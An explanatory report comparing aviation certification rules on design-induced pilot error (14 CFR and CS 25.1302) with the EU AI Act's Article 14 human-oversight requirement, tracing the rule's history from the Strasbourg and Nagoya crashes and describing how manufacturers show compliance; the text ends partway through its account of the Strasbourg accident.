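# Aviation's rules on design-induced pilot error compared with human oversight requirements for AI

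## What is being compared, and why?

Aviation law and European AI law both contain rules about designing machines for the people who supervise them. Since 2013 in the United States, and somewhat earlier in Europe, makers of large airliners have had to show that flight deck equipment helps pilots notice their own errors and recover from them. The US regulation is 14 CFR 25.1302 and its European counterpart is CS 25.1302, together called "the flight deck rule" here. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, requires that certain AI systems allow people to oversee them effectively. Manufacturers have already had to produce evidence under the flight deck rule, but nobody has yet had to do so under Article 14, whose obligations begin in December 2027.

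Two invented cases show what each rule is for.

A pilot is bringing an airliner down through cloud. The pilot sets the descent with a dial, and a push-button determines whether the number is an angle or a speed. The pilot wants an angle of 3.3 degrees and turns the dial until the two digits appear. But the button is in the speed position, so the window shows -33 instead of -3.3, which means 3,300 feet a minute. At 180 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 1,050 feet a minute, so the aircraft is sinking about three times as fast as the pilot thinks, even though the autopilot is working perfectly. Although the pilot made the mistake, the equipment should make it easy to see.

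A recruiter has 150 applications for one job and uses software that scores each from 0 to 100. A well-qualified applicant gets 22 because the software misread the layout of a foreign diploma. The recruiter is responsible for catching such mistakes, and could open the file, see the diploma and overrule the score. But the scores have looked sensible all week, so the recruiter accepts this one with the rest.

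In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to the FAA's account of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*, the crew's conversation suggested that they planned to descend at 3.3 degrees, but they had actually commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. Investigators suspected that the crew had selected the wrong mode by accident but could not establish this conclusively. The Commission of Investigation still recommended an unambiguous display.

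Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do, as when an autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude. Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about what an automated system is doing. For example, a driver may think the cruise control will brake for the car ahead when it only holds a set speed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, as when someone follows a satnav down a road that is visibly closed. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and are able to understand, disregard, override or stop it. For example, a loan officer may review the refusals that a credit-scoring system proposes and have the power to reverse them.

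A design-induced error, which the FAA calls "design-related", is a mistake by a trained user that the design of the equipment made more likely. The dial is the obvious example, but the recruiter's lapse could be one too, if the screen shows the score in large type and puts the diploma three clicks away. The pilot, like the recruiter, is supervising a machine, in his case one that is carrying out the wrong instruction. In both cases, harm follows unless a person notices something, and the designer has some influence over whether they notice it.

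### How an aircraft design gets approved

An airliner cannot enter service until an aviation authority has approved its design. In the United States that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the EU and four neighbouring countries it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which took on the work in 2003. The approval, called a type certificate, covers the design, so the authority does not repeat it for each aircraft built to that design.

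The manufacturer has to show that the design meets the rules. The authority decides which rules apply, agrees what will count as proof, and checks the result. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides this process into seven phases, two of them about manufacturing, and EASA's *From idea to the sky* divides it into four stages, but the core is the same. The process starts with the certification basis, which lists the rules the design must meet and the dated version of each. Under the EU provisions in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the versions are normally those in force when the manufacturer applies. A new rule therefore applies to new applications first and does not by itself reopen an older aircraft's existing approval.

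Next the two sides agree on the means of compliance, the kind of evidence that will show that each rule is met, such as an analysis or a simulator test. Producing that evidence takes longest. EASA's *Aircraft certification* gives five years as the standard period for a large aircraft, with extensions if necessary. EASA estimates that the whole process takes five to seven years for a large aircraft, and the FAA estimates five to nine years for a new type.

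When a design has a feature that the existing rules never anticipated, the authority writes "special conditions" for it. Airbus wanted to build a new fuel tank into the fuselage of the A321XLR, so EASA set extra conditions on fire, crash safety and occupant protection. Although the A321XLR is a derivative of an aircraft already in service, EASA and Airbus held more than 400 technical meetings and produced, reviewed and signed off over 500 documents before its approval, and three test aircraft flew 900 hours.

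The authorities do not check everything themselves. EASA decides how closely to look based on how likely it is that a failure to comply has gone unnoticed and how much damage it could do. It takes into account how novel and complex the design is, and the manufacturer's record. The FAA delegates some of its tasks to qualified people and organisations in the industry. After approval, the holder of a type certificate must still report occurrences that could make the aircraft unsafe and propose corrections. Each agency validates the other's certificates, so an airliner sold in both Europe and the United States goes through both agencies.

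### Binding rules and guidance

A binding rule states what a manufacturer must achieve, and guidance describes a way of achieving it that the authority expects to accept. Much of the practical content tends to be in the guidance, and people who quote a rule often mean the guidance.

In the United States, manufacturers must comply with regulation 25.1302. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) is an advisory circular that explains how to do so, and is, in its own words, "neither mandatory nor regulatory in nature". It suggests, for example, a laboratory test of whether a display stays visible in the brightest expected light, backed by an analysis of the angles from which the sun could strike it. A manufacturer may propose another method. If the FAA comes to believe that following the circular would not achieve compliance in a particular case, it can demand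 more evidence or a design change.

Europe achieves much the same result less directly. CS 25.1302 is a certification specification, and EASA's *FAQ n.19117* explains that such specifications are non-binding standards until they become part of an agreed certification basis, which makes them binding on that applicant. The "acceptable means of compliance" beneath them are optional. A manufacturer that follows these is presumed to have complied, but it may use another method if it provides evidence that the method works as well.

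The AI Act is binding law throughout the EU. It is supplemented by optional material, mainly European technical standards called harmonised standards. Once the EU has cited these in its Official Journal, anyone who follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Article 14 is short, and how demanding it is will depend a good deal on what the optional material contains.

### How the AI Act sorts systems and divides duties

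The AI Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. It has four risk classes, and the lowest, which includes spam filters and video games, carries no obligations. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made when the law was still a proposal, that 85% of AI systems would fall into this class. Chatbots belong to a class with transparency duties, so users must be told that they are not talking to a person. The highest class consists of practices that the law bans, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk AI systems are one class below and must meet strict product requirements, including human oversight. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, an introduction for the public, lists recruitment and the granting of loans as examples of high-risk uses.

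A system can be high-risk because its use is on the Act's list, which covers eight sensitive areas, or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The European Commission's *Employment* includes a worked example of a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations. The Commission, the EU's executive body, still classes the tool as high-risk because its rankings remain a primary input to the decision. A system that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because that is a narrow procedural task. In another example, a ride-hailing platform's software sets drivers' pay. Humans formally oversee it, but in practice the algorithm alone decides, and appeals rarely change the outcome. The Commission evidently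 does not treat a formal power to intervene as proof that anyone uses it.

The Act places most duties on two parties, the provider and the deployer, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity. In the invented case, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter is the overseer, the person assigned to carry out human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's *Article 14* lets the provider build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer has to follow the instructions for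 use and, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, choose overseers who have the competence, training, authority and support they need.

Manufacturer, airline and pilot stand in roughly the same relation, with one important difference. The FAA lets a manufacturer assume that the crew is qualified, and trained and checked on the equipment, because separate rules on who may fly an airliner guarantee it. A company that sells hiring software cannot rely on such rules, because recruiters are not licensed.

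### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why a competent person with a working override is often not a sufficient safeguard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, focused mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect.

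She starts with the designer, who sees the human operator as unreliable and tries to replace the operator with automation. The operator keeps the tasks that the designer can't automate, whether or not they form a job that a person can do well. Those tasks are typically watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not keep them attentive either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

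Even an operator who never got bored would face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" in monitoring the computer. The plant's owner installed it because it does the job better than the operator, working faster and weighing more factors at once. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions step by step as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to reject them.

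Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without practice, and so does the ability to recall how the process behaves. An operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that picture, and needs more skill than usual because the plant is behaving strangely. Automatic control can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, since their operators almost never have to take over.

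Bainbridge proposed remedies and was not arguing against automation. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise in simulators. Machines should fail in obvious ways. If a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She was wary of the popular idea of keeping operators alert by giving them more to catch, because they would stop trusting the computer if this meant making it fail more often.

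The paper's argument relies on other people's experiments, and parts of it fit the recruiter better than others. The half-hour limit concerns people watching a display on which nothing changes, whereas the recruiter handles a new case every few minutes. The point about checking a supposedly better judge applies almost fully, as does the point about skill if recruiters stop reading applications themselves.

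People can also make a system safer. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to Bainbridge's themes, argues that specialists tend to treat human variability as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. The FAA likewise credits flight crews with a positive contribution to safety, because they can assess a changing situation and make reasoned decisions. The flight deck rule and Article 14 both depend on people sometimes being able to rescue a situation in this way.

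### The question

What must a rule require, and what evidence must it call for, to establish that a person who can intervene will do so in time?

"In time" has a fairly exact meaning here. The person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act, and all of it has to fit into the time before harm becomes unavoidable:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time available*

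Suppose the pilot in the first case is 3,000 feet above the ground. Descending at 3,300 feet a minute, the aircraft would hit the ground in about 55 seconds, and the pilot has less time than that because levelling off takes height. The recruiter has until the rejection goes out, which may be days. But nothing on the screen marks the score as wrong, so the recruiter might never notice the error, even with extra days. A test showing that the override button works measures only the time to act once the error has been noticed.

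## How did pilot error caused by design become a certification matter, and why did it take 17 years?

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The crew's control inputs had been opposing the autopilot's. The autopilot's design allowed a pilot to unintentionally put the aircraft so far out of trim that it would not hold its attitude unless someone pushed or pulled hard on the controls. That October, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA set up a group to review safety in highly automated cockpits. The group reported on 18 June 1996 and recommended that certification cover design-induced error. The FAA published such a rule on 3 May 2013, almost 17 years after the report.

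### The 1996 report

The FAA published the group's findings as *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The group's members were mostly test pilots, engineers and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. They came from the FAA, NASA and the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), through which European countries agreed on aviation rules before EASA existed. Three university researchers advised them.

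The team had limited time and ran no experiments. It read accident reports, pilots' own incident reports, research papers and trade journals, and met with manufacturers, airlines, pilots' associations and researchers.

Accident statistics alone were of limited use. The world's jet airliners had had two to three accidents per million departures for 20 years, but the contribution of a single display or training course cannot be worked out from that rate. The team repeatedly heard that a feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident. It thought this ignored warning signs, so it also studied incidents, common errors and what pilots found difficult in training. It also had a reason not to wait for more crashes, since departures had almost doubled in 20 years and a constant accident rate therefore meant almost twice as many accidents a year.

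The study covered aircraft from four manufacturers, and people were worried about mode confusion in every type. Pilots said they often asked, "What is it doing now?" The team concluded that the weaknesses were general and that correcting one feature at a time would not make flying fundamentally safer.

Its most telling example for certification was the Strasbourg accident. During the A320's approval, someone had pointed out that the angle and speed displays looked similar. The design went through anyway, in the belief that other displays would clear up any confusion and that crews would follow the procedures for monitoring their descent. "This belief appears to have been incorrect," the team wrote. No rule had required the manufacturer to show that crews who confused the two displays would catch the mistake.

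The report made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the UK Parliament. Many concerned training, research and communication between organisations. The one that led to the flight deck rule asked the FAA to approve a design only after the manufacturer had evaluated it for design-induced errors and their consequences. Existing rules dealt mainly with workload, but the team considered error just as fundamental.

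The team noted that people readily agree that automation should suit its users but then disagree about how to achieve this. It warned that existing methods of analysing error might not be good enough, and that developing ones acceptable to both the FAA and industry "may take a great deal of time and effort". It proposed that a working group of authorities, industry and researchers start as soon as possible.

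### The working group and the draft it abandoned

The FAA's *Flight Crew Error* (1999) dates that group's assignment to 22 July 1999, three years after the report. The group's job was harmonisation, writing one rule for both sides of the Atlantic so that manufacturers would not have to satisfy two. It delivered its final report on 15 June 2004.

According to EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 15/2004* (2004), in the intervening years the group compared the existing American and European rules with what theory and experience suggested about crew error, and found 33 deficiencies serious enough to act on. The rules covered many individual devices, but none dealt with error across the flight deck as a whole, even though a crew's mistake typically involves more than one piece of equipment.

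For over a year the group worked on a rule that addressed crew error directly. It would have required a manufacturer to show that its design helped crews avoid errors, notice them and recover from them. The approach was attractive because accident studies had repeatedly identified crew error as a factor, and the rule would have covered such errors whatever design feature was responsible.

The group drafted many versions of the rule, but none was workable. Part of it required manufacturers to prove a negative, that errors could not occur, and nobody found wording that limited its scope. The rule seemed to regulate the behaviour of crews more than the design of aircraft. It also seemed to encourage manufacturers to calculate the probability of an error, although the experts agreed that there was no sound method for doing so.

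So the group in effect stopped asking for proof that crews would not make errors. Instead, it listed attributes that a design must have, such as predictable behaviour, that were known to make errors rarer or easier to catch. These attributes are easier to tie to a means of compliance, and they give a manufacturer and an authority something specific to argue about. EASA acknowledged that a list may have gaps that a rule about error would have covered. Part of the abandoned draft survived as a final paragraph on error management.

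Manufacturers felt the effects before the group finished. In March 2001 the JAA published an interim policy on human factors in flight deck design, and the authorities applied it through special conditions to new projects including the Airbus A380, the Boeing 7E7 (later the 787) and the Embraer 170 and 190. The policy covered only novel features and set no minimum level of safety, but Airbus later said the policy had required "heavy additional demonstrations". So for some new aircraft, the gap between the 1996 report and a real demand for evidence was closer to five years than 17.

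### Europe first, then the United States

EASA moved quickly at first. Its drafting instructions, *Flight Crew Error/Flight Crew Performance Considerations in the Flight Deck Certification Process* (2004), are dated 5 July 2004, less than three weeks after the working group's report. EASA published its proposal that November and had received 82 comments by February 2005, but it took about two years to reply to them.

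EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 15-2004* contains those replies. Airbus worried that if Europe acted before the FAA's intentions were clear, manufacturers could face two different rules and the cost of meeting both. It wanted to keep the interim policy until the two authorities could adopt the new rule together. EASA answered that the FAA had taken part throughout, would follow EASA's lead, and should begin its own rulemaking immediately after the European rule appeared.

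The FAA's comments were mostly about the guidance. The FAA said the draft explained how to tell whether a crew could manage a given error but gave no method for identifying which errors a manufacturer had to consider. It also wanted the guidance to say that information must support the crew's task without contributing to confusion or errors. EASA refused, arguing that "you can not show the absence of something", the same difficulty that had caused the earlier draft to fail. It also decided to remove similar words from the passage on controls.

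EASA adopted the rule in late May 2007 at the earliest. The FAA says the rule was adopted in 2006, in Amendment 3 to CS-25, EASA's specifications for large aeroplanes. But EASA was still inviting reactions to its replies until 20 May 2007, and it had promised not to decide until at least two months after publishing them.

In its comments to EASA, the FAA had estimated that the working group would start reviewing a draft in late summer 2005, but the American proposal was not published until 3 February 2011. The FAA gave harmonisation with Europe as the reason for the proposal. It also acknowledged that authorities had previously accepted designs they knew contributed to error, reasoning that training or procedures would make up for it. "We now know that such an approach may be inappropriate," the FAA wrote.

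### What the commenters wanted

Six organisations commented, and none opposed the rule. Boeing welcomed it, and Airbus commented only on the guidance. The more substantial objections came from Cessna, which makes business jets, and Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics. The FAA answered them in the final rule of May 2013.

Cessna called the rule's content "good and valuable" but expected showing compliance to be a large burden, partly because it would need to bring in human factors specialists. It also said that authorities had little experience with such "highly subjective criteria", so agencies, and even offices within one agency, would reach different conclusions. The FAA replied that disagreement comes from having no criteria at all, and that the methods would improve with use. Both positions have some merit. The FAA's own team had complained in 1996 that without objective standards,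 the opinions of individual officials become the standard. Requiring a "clear and unambiguous" display leaves less room for disagreement, but someone still has to judge what is clear.

Garmin said that "very few applicants have truly complied with the EASA rule". There had been few entirely new aircraft since 2006, and most projects modify existing ones, which often do not have to meet the latest requirements. The FAA replied that a separate regulation already decides which modifications must meet newer rules, and that it had counted the costs when it made that regulation. This answered Garmin's point about cost but not its more awkward point about compliance, which suggests that by 2013 the European rule had produced little experience to learn from.

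Both companies also asked who would check compliance. The FAA had no arrangement for delegating human factors findings to industry, and Cessna predicted delays while manufacturers waited for the FAA's few specialists. The FAA said it would not fully delegate these findings until its own staff and the delegates had gained experience, which it described as normal for a new standard.

Another exchange concerned the proposal's example of a crew that ignores a genuine alert, mistaking it for a nuisance alert. Mitsubishi wanted the example removed, and Cessna thought the rule should focus on reducing nuisance alerts. The FAA kept the example and pointed out that another regulation already dealt with nuisance alerts. If a system often raises false alarms, its design may lead the crew to ignore a real one, and the FAA wanted the rule to cover that.

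The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), wanted the rule to go further and favour designs that keep crews actively involved in controlling the aircraft over designs that leave them monitoring. It argued that active crews understand the situation better, detect failures more easily and intervene sooner. This is close to the problem Bainbridge had described 30 years earlier. The FAA declined, because requiring crews to be involved in every system could add a lot of workload. It did agree that a design should let the crew understand the situation, detect failures and recognise in time that they need to intervene. So the rule requires that monitoring be possible, but lets the manufacturer decide how much of the pilot's job should be monitoring.

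None of these comments changed the text of the rule. The FAA made one clarification on its own initiative.

### No added cost and no added safety

US agencies have to weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits. The FAA found that this rule would add no cost for manufacturers and no safety benefit, because the manufacturers it reviewed already met the European rule or intended to, and the American rule had the same requirements.

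This finding concerned a second rule, identical to the European one. The FAA said that complying with the European rule made errors less likely and helped crews detect and recover from them. The benefit it claimed for its own rule was cooperation between the two authorities.

The reasoning holds only if manufacturers' intentions reliably predicted what they would do, and Garmin had just given a reason to doubt that. The FAA also wrote that nobody had commented on the equivalent finding in its proposal, although a few pages earlier it had replied to comments from Cessna and Garmin about costs.

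Because the FAA followed Europe and attributed all the costs and benefits to the European rule, it did not have to estimate how many accidents designing against pilot error would prevent. The 1996 team had warned that such effects are hard to measure, so the cost of a safety improvement, which is easy to measure, tends to get more attention.

### Where the 17 years went

The official documents give dates more often than reasons, so the last column of this table is partly inference.

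| Period | Length | What happened | What probably took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 to July 1999 | 3 years 1 month | Authorities considered the report and set up a working group | Unexplained |
| July 1999 to June 2004 | 4 years 11 months | The group found 33 deficiencies and drafted a rule | Seeking agreement, with some analysis |
| June 2004 to May 2007 or later | At least 2 years 11 months | EASA proposed the rule, answered comments and adopted it | Ordinary rulemaking and coordination with the FAA |
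| 2007 to February 2011 | Up to 3 years 9 months | The FAA prepared its proposal | Ordinary rulemaking, at a pace nobody explained |
| February 2011 to May 2013 | 2 years 3 months | The FAA took comments and issued the final rule | Ordinary rulemaking |

Little of the 17 years was spent gathering evidence about accidents. Most of that work took place in the two years between the Nagoya crash and the 1996 report, before the 17 years began. The figures changed little afterwards. In 1996 the FAA's team cited the crew as a primary contributor in over 60% of accidents, and in 2004 EASA quoted a Boeing figure of 67%. The working group's analysis of the existing rules did provide evidence of a kind, but about gaps in regulation rather than accidents.

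Working out what to require took longer than any other stage. Some of that time went to negotiation and some to a real intellectual problem, as the year spent on the abandoned draft suggests. The time spent on that problem was arguably not wasted, because a regulator in a hurry in 1997 might well have adopted the error-based version and then discovered that nobody could show compliance with it.

The delay after 2004 is harder to defend. The text already existed, both authorities supported it, and the final American rule differed little from the European one. The most likely explanation for the FAA's slowness is that its delay exempted few manufacturers, since those that wanted to sell in Europe had to meet EASA's rule anyway. But the FAA did not give this reason, and other priorities or a shortage of specialists could also explain the delay.

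### The problems that remained in September 2013

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, 2013) came out four months after the final rule and describes how crews were working with automation. It came from a study that two joint FAA-industry bodies had launched to update the 1996 report, as the Flight Safety Foundation (2006) announced at the time.

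This group had far more data than its predecessor. It reviewed 26 accidents and 20 major incidents from around the world, along with 734 incident reports that US pilots and controllers submitted between 2001 and 2007. It interviewed 11 airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. It also used records from 9,155 ordinary flights, on which trained observers sat in the cockpit and noted what went wrong and how the crew dealt with it.

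The observers saw pilots succeed, which accident files cannot show. Aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights, and crews usually handled them. The group's first finding was that pilots often reduce risk and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

Investigators had cited mode selection errors in seven of the 26 accidents (27%). In more than half, pilots were "out of the control loop", meaning they were not following the aircraft's operation closely enough to be ready to take over. In about a quarter, they had been overconfident in the automation. The group selected this small set of accidents because automation or control of the flight path was relevant, and it warned against reading the percentages as rates for all accidents.

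Manufacturers and airlines had been trying to deal with mode confusion since 1996. Some newer flight decks showed the selected mode only on the pilot's main display, so that pilots would look there instead of at the panel where they had selected it. Some airlines had pilots call out every mode change. The group judged such measures "only partially successful". The observers' notes help explain why, because they show that crews could make the right call-outs, cross-check each other and still be confused about what the aircraft would do next. Crews that avoided confusion anticipated a mode's effect before selecting it, which took more knowledge and discussion than the procedures required. Several airlines thought they had stressed mode awareness so much that pilots were paying too little attention to the flight path.

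The group also found that regulators needed more human factors expertise than they had, which supports Cessna's worry about waiting for specialists. Some manufacturers still used human factors experts inconsistently or called them in late. The group made 18 recommendations, but AINonline (2014) complained that some were not specific enough. On manual flying, for example, the group asked for "standards and guidance" to maintain pilots' skills.

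These findings don't show whether the flight deck rule works, because the group used only accidents whose final reports were available by July 2009, and almost all the aircraft involved must have had their designs approved before the rule existed. The group listed the 1996 recommendation on design-induced error as having led to the new regulation, and called for further improvements in how authorities consider human performance during certification. It also expected any further rules to be harder to justify, because the accident rate was the lowest it had ever been.

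## What does the aviation rule require, and how is compliance shown?

The flight deck rule lists properties that a flight deck must have. The American version fits on one page, but the FAA's circular on how to comply with it is 54 pages long, not counting the appendices. EASA's guidance covers much the same material. Most of the guidance concerns how a manufacturer can demonstrate the required properties.

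The rule applies to equipment that pilots use to operate the aircraft from their normal seats, such as the autopilot controls and the displays. It does not cover, for instance, a circuit breaker that only maintenance staff use. Under the FAA's text, unchanged since 2013, the manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform every task that goes with its function, both with each item alone and with the items in combination. A new display can therefore fail to comply because one of its symbols conflicts with a similar symbol on the display beside it.

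### The four paragraphs

Paragraph (a) requires controls and information for every task, in emergencies as well as on ordinary flights. A review of EASA's existing rules had found no such requirement, though EASA conceded that it may seem obvious. In practice, the manufacturer has to write down what each piece of equipment is for and what the crew does with it. The FAA does not accept "enhance situation awareness" as a sufficient description of a display's purpose, because the phrase could fit very different displays. It wants to know which decisions and actions the crew will base on the display.

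Paragraph (b) requires those controls and that information to be clear and unambiguous, with a precision that suits the task. Pilots must be able to read the information and understand it in the context of the task. Too much precision is also a fault, because extra digits make a display harder to read. Controls and information must be as accessible as the urgency, frequency and duration of the task demand, so a control that pilots need immediately should not be several menus down. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had. The position of a switch may not be enough for this, because a valve can stay shut after the pilot sets its switch to "open".

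Paragraph (c) is mainly about automation. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. The FAA takes this to mean that a trained crew can know what a system is doing and why. Pilots need to know only the behaviour that affects how they fly, not the computer code. An automated system's displays should show the crew what it is doing, what it is trying to do and what it will do next.

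Modes make this difficult because the same action can have different results in different modes. The FAA therefore recommends simple designs that display the current mode at all times and announce any change the crew did not command. It also recommends that the way to engage a mode not depend on the current mode.

To intervene, pilots need to know what the automation is doing and how to change it, as well as having an off switch. If an air traffic controller gives the crew a new altitude, for example, the crew needs to know which mode the autopilot is in, which options would take the aircraft to that altitude, how to select one, and how to tell whether it is working.

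Under the guidance, paragraph (c) does not apply to systems that run themselves, which other rules cover. The FAA's examples are engine controllers, which regulate the engines by computer, and yaw dampers, which suppress the aircraft's tendency to swing from side to side. EASA adds fly-by-wire systems, which carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. The regulation contains no such exception, so whether paragraph (c) applies to a system depends on a judgement about how much the crew will need to interact with it. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, when it describes the system's function and the crew's tasks.

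Even well-trained crews using well-designed equipment make mistakes, so paragraph (d) requires the equipment to include means of managing the errors one can reasonably expect when crews use it.

### The limits on paragraph (d)

The FAA's text excludes four kinds of error from paragraph (d):

- errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand
- errors that result from malicious intent
- errors that result from recklessness
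- errors that result from violence or threats, including anything a pilot does under duress

EASA's text names only manual flying and otherwise assumes that the crew acts in good faith. The FAA considers the effect the same. Good faith covers some deliberate acts as well as slips. For example, a crew may intentionally do the wrong thing because a badly designed procedure does not match the controls.

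An error counts as reasonably expected if crews have made it with comparable equipment, or if it can be predicted from general knowledge of human performance. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a possible error just because nobody has made it on this aircraft yet.

Because the rule assumes a trained crew, a design does not have to make up for poor training or inexperience. But if a manufacturer seeks approval before a training programme exists, the FAA expects it to document any novel or complex features, and any assumptions behind the design, that could affect training time or procedures. The specialists who set pilots' training requirements can then take these into account.

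The phrase "to the extent practicable" covers both cost and operation. A manufacturer does not have to add a safeguard whose cost is out of proportion to its benefit, or one that would hinder the crew. The FAA gives the example of a guard over the control that shuts down an engine. The guard prevents accidental use, but too many guards would slow a crew that must quickly shut down an engine on fire. The phrase appears only in paragraph (d), so a manufacturer can argue that a particular means of managing errors is impracticable, but cannot use the phrase to defend an ambiguous display.

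### Four routes to managing an error

The guidance describes four ways to satisfy paragraph (d):

1. The crew can detect the error, recover from it, or both.
2. The effects of the error are evident to the crew, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely.
3. The design discourages the error, for example with a guard over a switch or a request for confirmation.
4. The system's logic or a fault-tolerant design prevents the error from having an effect.

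The FAA says in one place that a design may use one or more of these four routes, but elsewhere it joins all four with "and". EASA clearly requires at least one and lists them broadly in order of preference, with detection ahead of prevention. EASA does not explain the order, but both agencies warn against adding too many protections for a given error. Protections can stop a crew from using its judgement in a situation the designer did not foresee, and pilots may find ways around protections that are a nuisance in daily use.

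The first route's wording, "detect and/or recover", is too loose. Taken literally, it would allow a design that lets pilots reverse a mistake but doesn't help them notice it. The rest of the guidance treats recovery as the step after detection, which makes more sense.

Information that helps a crew detect an error can take three forms. The first is what pilots see during normal monitoring. If a pilot turns the wrong knob and changes the heading, the displayed target heading changes too. The second is an indication of the error itself or of the condition it has caused. A warning that the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off works well because it shows the crew what they got wrong. A low hydraulic pressure alert works less well, since a pilot who has accidentally switched off the pump may think the pump has failed. The third is a general alarm that covers many possible errors, such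 as a warning that the aircraft is approaching the ground.

Designers can't always rely on alarms, because a system often cannot determine what the crew intended. It can reject a radio frequency that does not exist, but it cannot distinguish a valid but wrong altitude from the intended one. In such cases, pilots have to detect the error by scanning their instruments and interpreting what they see. The FAA requires this information to be available, noticeable and clearly related to the error.

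The manufacturer must show that the crew has controls and indications for recovering from an error, either by reversing it or by limiting its effects, and that the crew can be expected to use them in time. A written description may be enough to show that the controls exist. The FAA calls trials in a simulated flight deck "highly effective" for showing that the crew can use them in time.

### From a list of features to a body of evidence

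The manufacturer first lists the aircraft's systems and features and picks out those that involve the crew. It then describes each one's purpose and the tasks that go with it.

Next the manufacturer assesses each feature's novelty, complexity and integration. A feature is novel if, for example, it gives pilots a new way of interacting with a system or changes their responsibilities. The FAA judges complexity from the pilot's point of view and gives a knob with several modes as one example. Integration is how much systems depend on one another in ways that affect how the crew operates the aircraft. The manufacturer and the authority agree on which features need extra scrutiny, and there is no scoring formula. A feature that is both novel and complex will usually need more scrutiny than one that is novel but simple, though even familiar features have to comply with the rule.

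The manufacturer then works out which requirements apply to each feature and proposes a means of compliance for each pairing of feature and requirement. The resulting table is called a compliance matrix. The manufacturer can choose from five general means and can use several for the same requirement.

| Means of compliance | What the manufacturer provides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
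| Statement of similarity | A comparison with a system that already has approval | A cursor control identical to one on an existing aircraft | Features from different aircraft may clash on one flight deck |
| Design description | Drawings, a description of the layout or a design philosophy | A new alert that follows the existing philosophy for alerts | Often needs support from other evidence |
| Calculation or analysis | A study that does not need people to use the equipment | Whether pilots can see the instruments from their seats | The method or its assumptions may not be valid |
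| Evaluation | A report on a trial, which may use a mock-up or simulator | Whether pilots from 1.58 to 1.91 metres tall can reach the controls | The equipment or tasks may be unrealistic |
| Test | A report on a trial of equipment that matches the design awaiting approval | Whether displays show reflections in a darkened cockpit | In flight, the conditions of interest may be hard to produce safely |

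Evaluations and tests can both take place in a laboratory, a simulator or an aircraft, and they can look identical to the pilots taking part. But only a test requires equipment that conforms to the final design. An official from the authority attends tests but is generally absent from evaluations. Evaluations are therefore useful early, while changes are still cheap, but an authority has more reason to trust a test.

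The FAA limits this choice for some new designs. It requires tests, not analysis alone, to show that a new type of control will work in turbulence or extreme light. For a new way of managing the information on displays, it wants a simulation or flight test of typical operations.

The manufacturer should agree all this with the authority in advance, including the scenarios for any trial. A trial that the FAA agrees to count towards approval is given "certification credit". Manufacturers have an incentive to start these discussions early, because otherwise they may invest in a feature that the authority later rejects.

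### What happened at Strasbourg

The dial in this report's opening is an example of what the process has to catch. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the full account. The A320 was flying from Lyon to Strasbourg at night with 96 people on board, and 87 of them died. The captain had 162 flight hours on the A320, and the co-pilot had 61.

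The crew changed their planned approach when the controller warned of a delay. While briefing the new approach, the captain correctly converted the chart's 5.5% slope to an angle of 3.3 degrees. The controller's radar guidance then failed to line the aircraft up with the approach path. Both pilots were busy correcting this when the captain started the descent.

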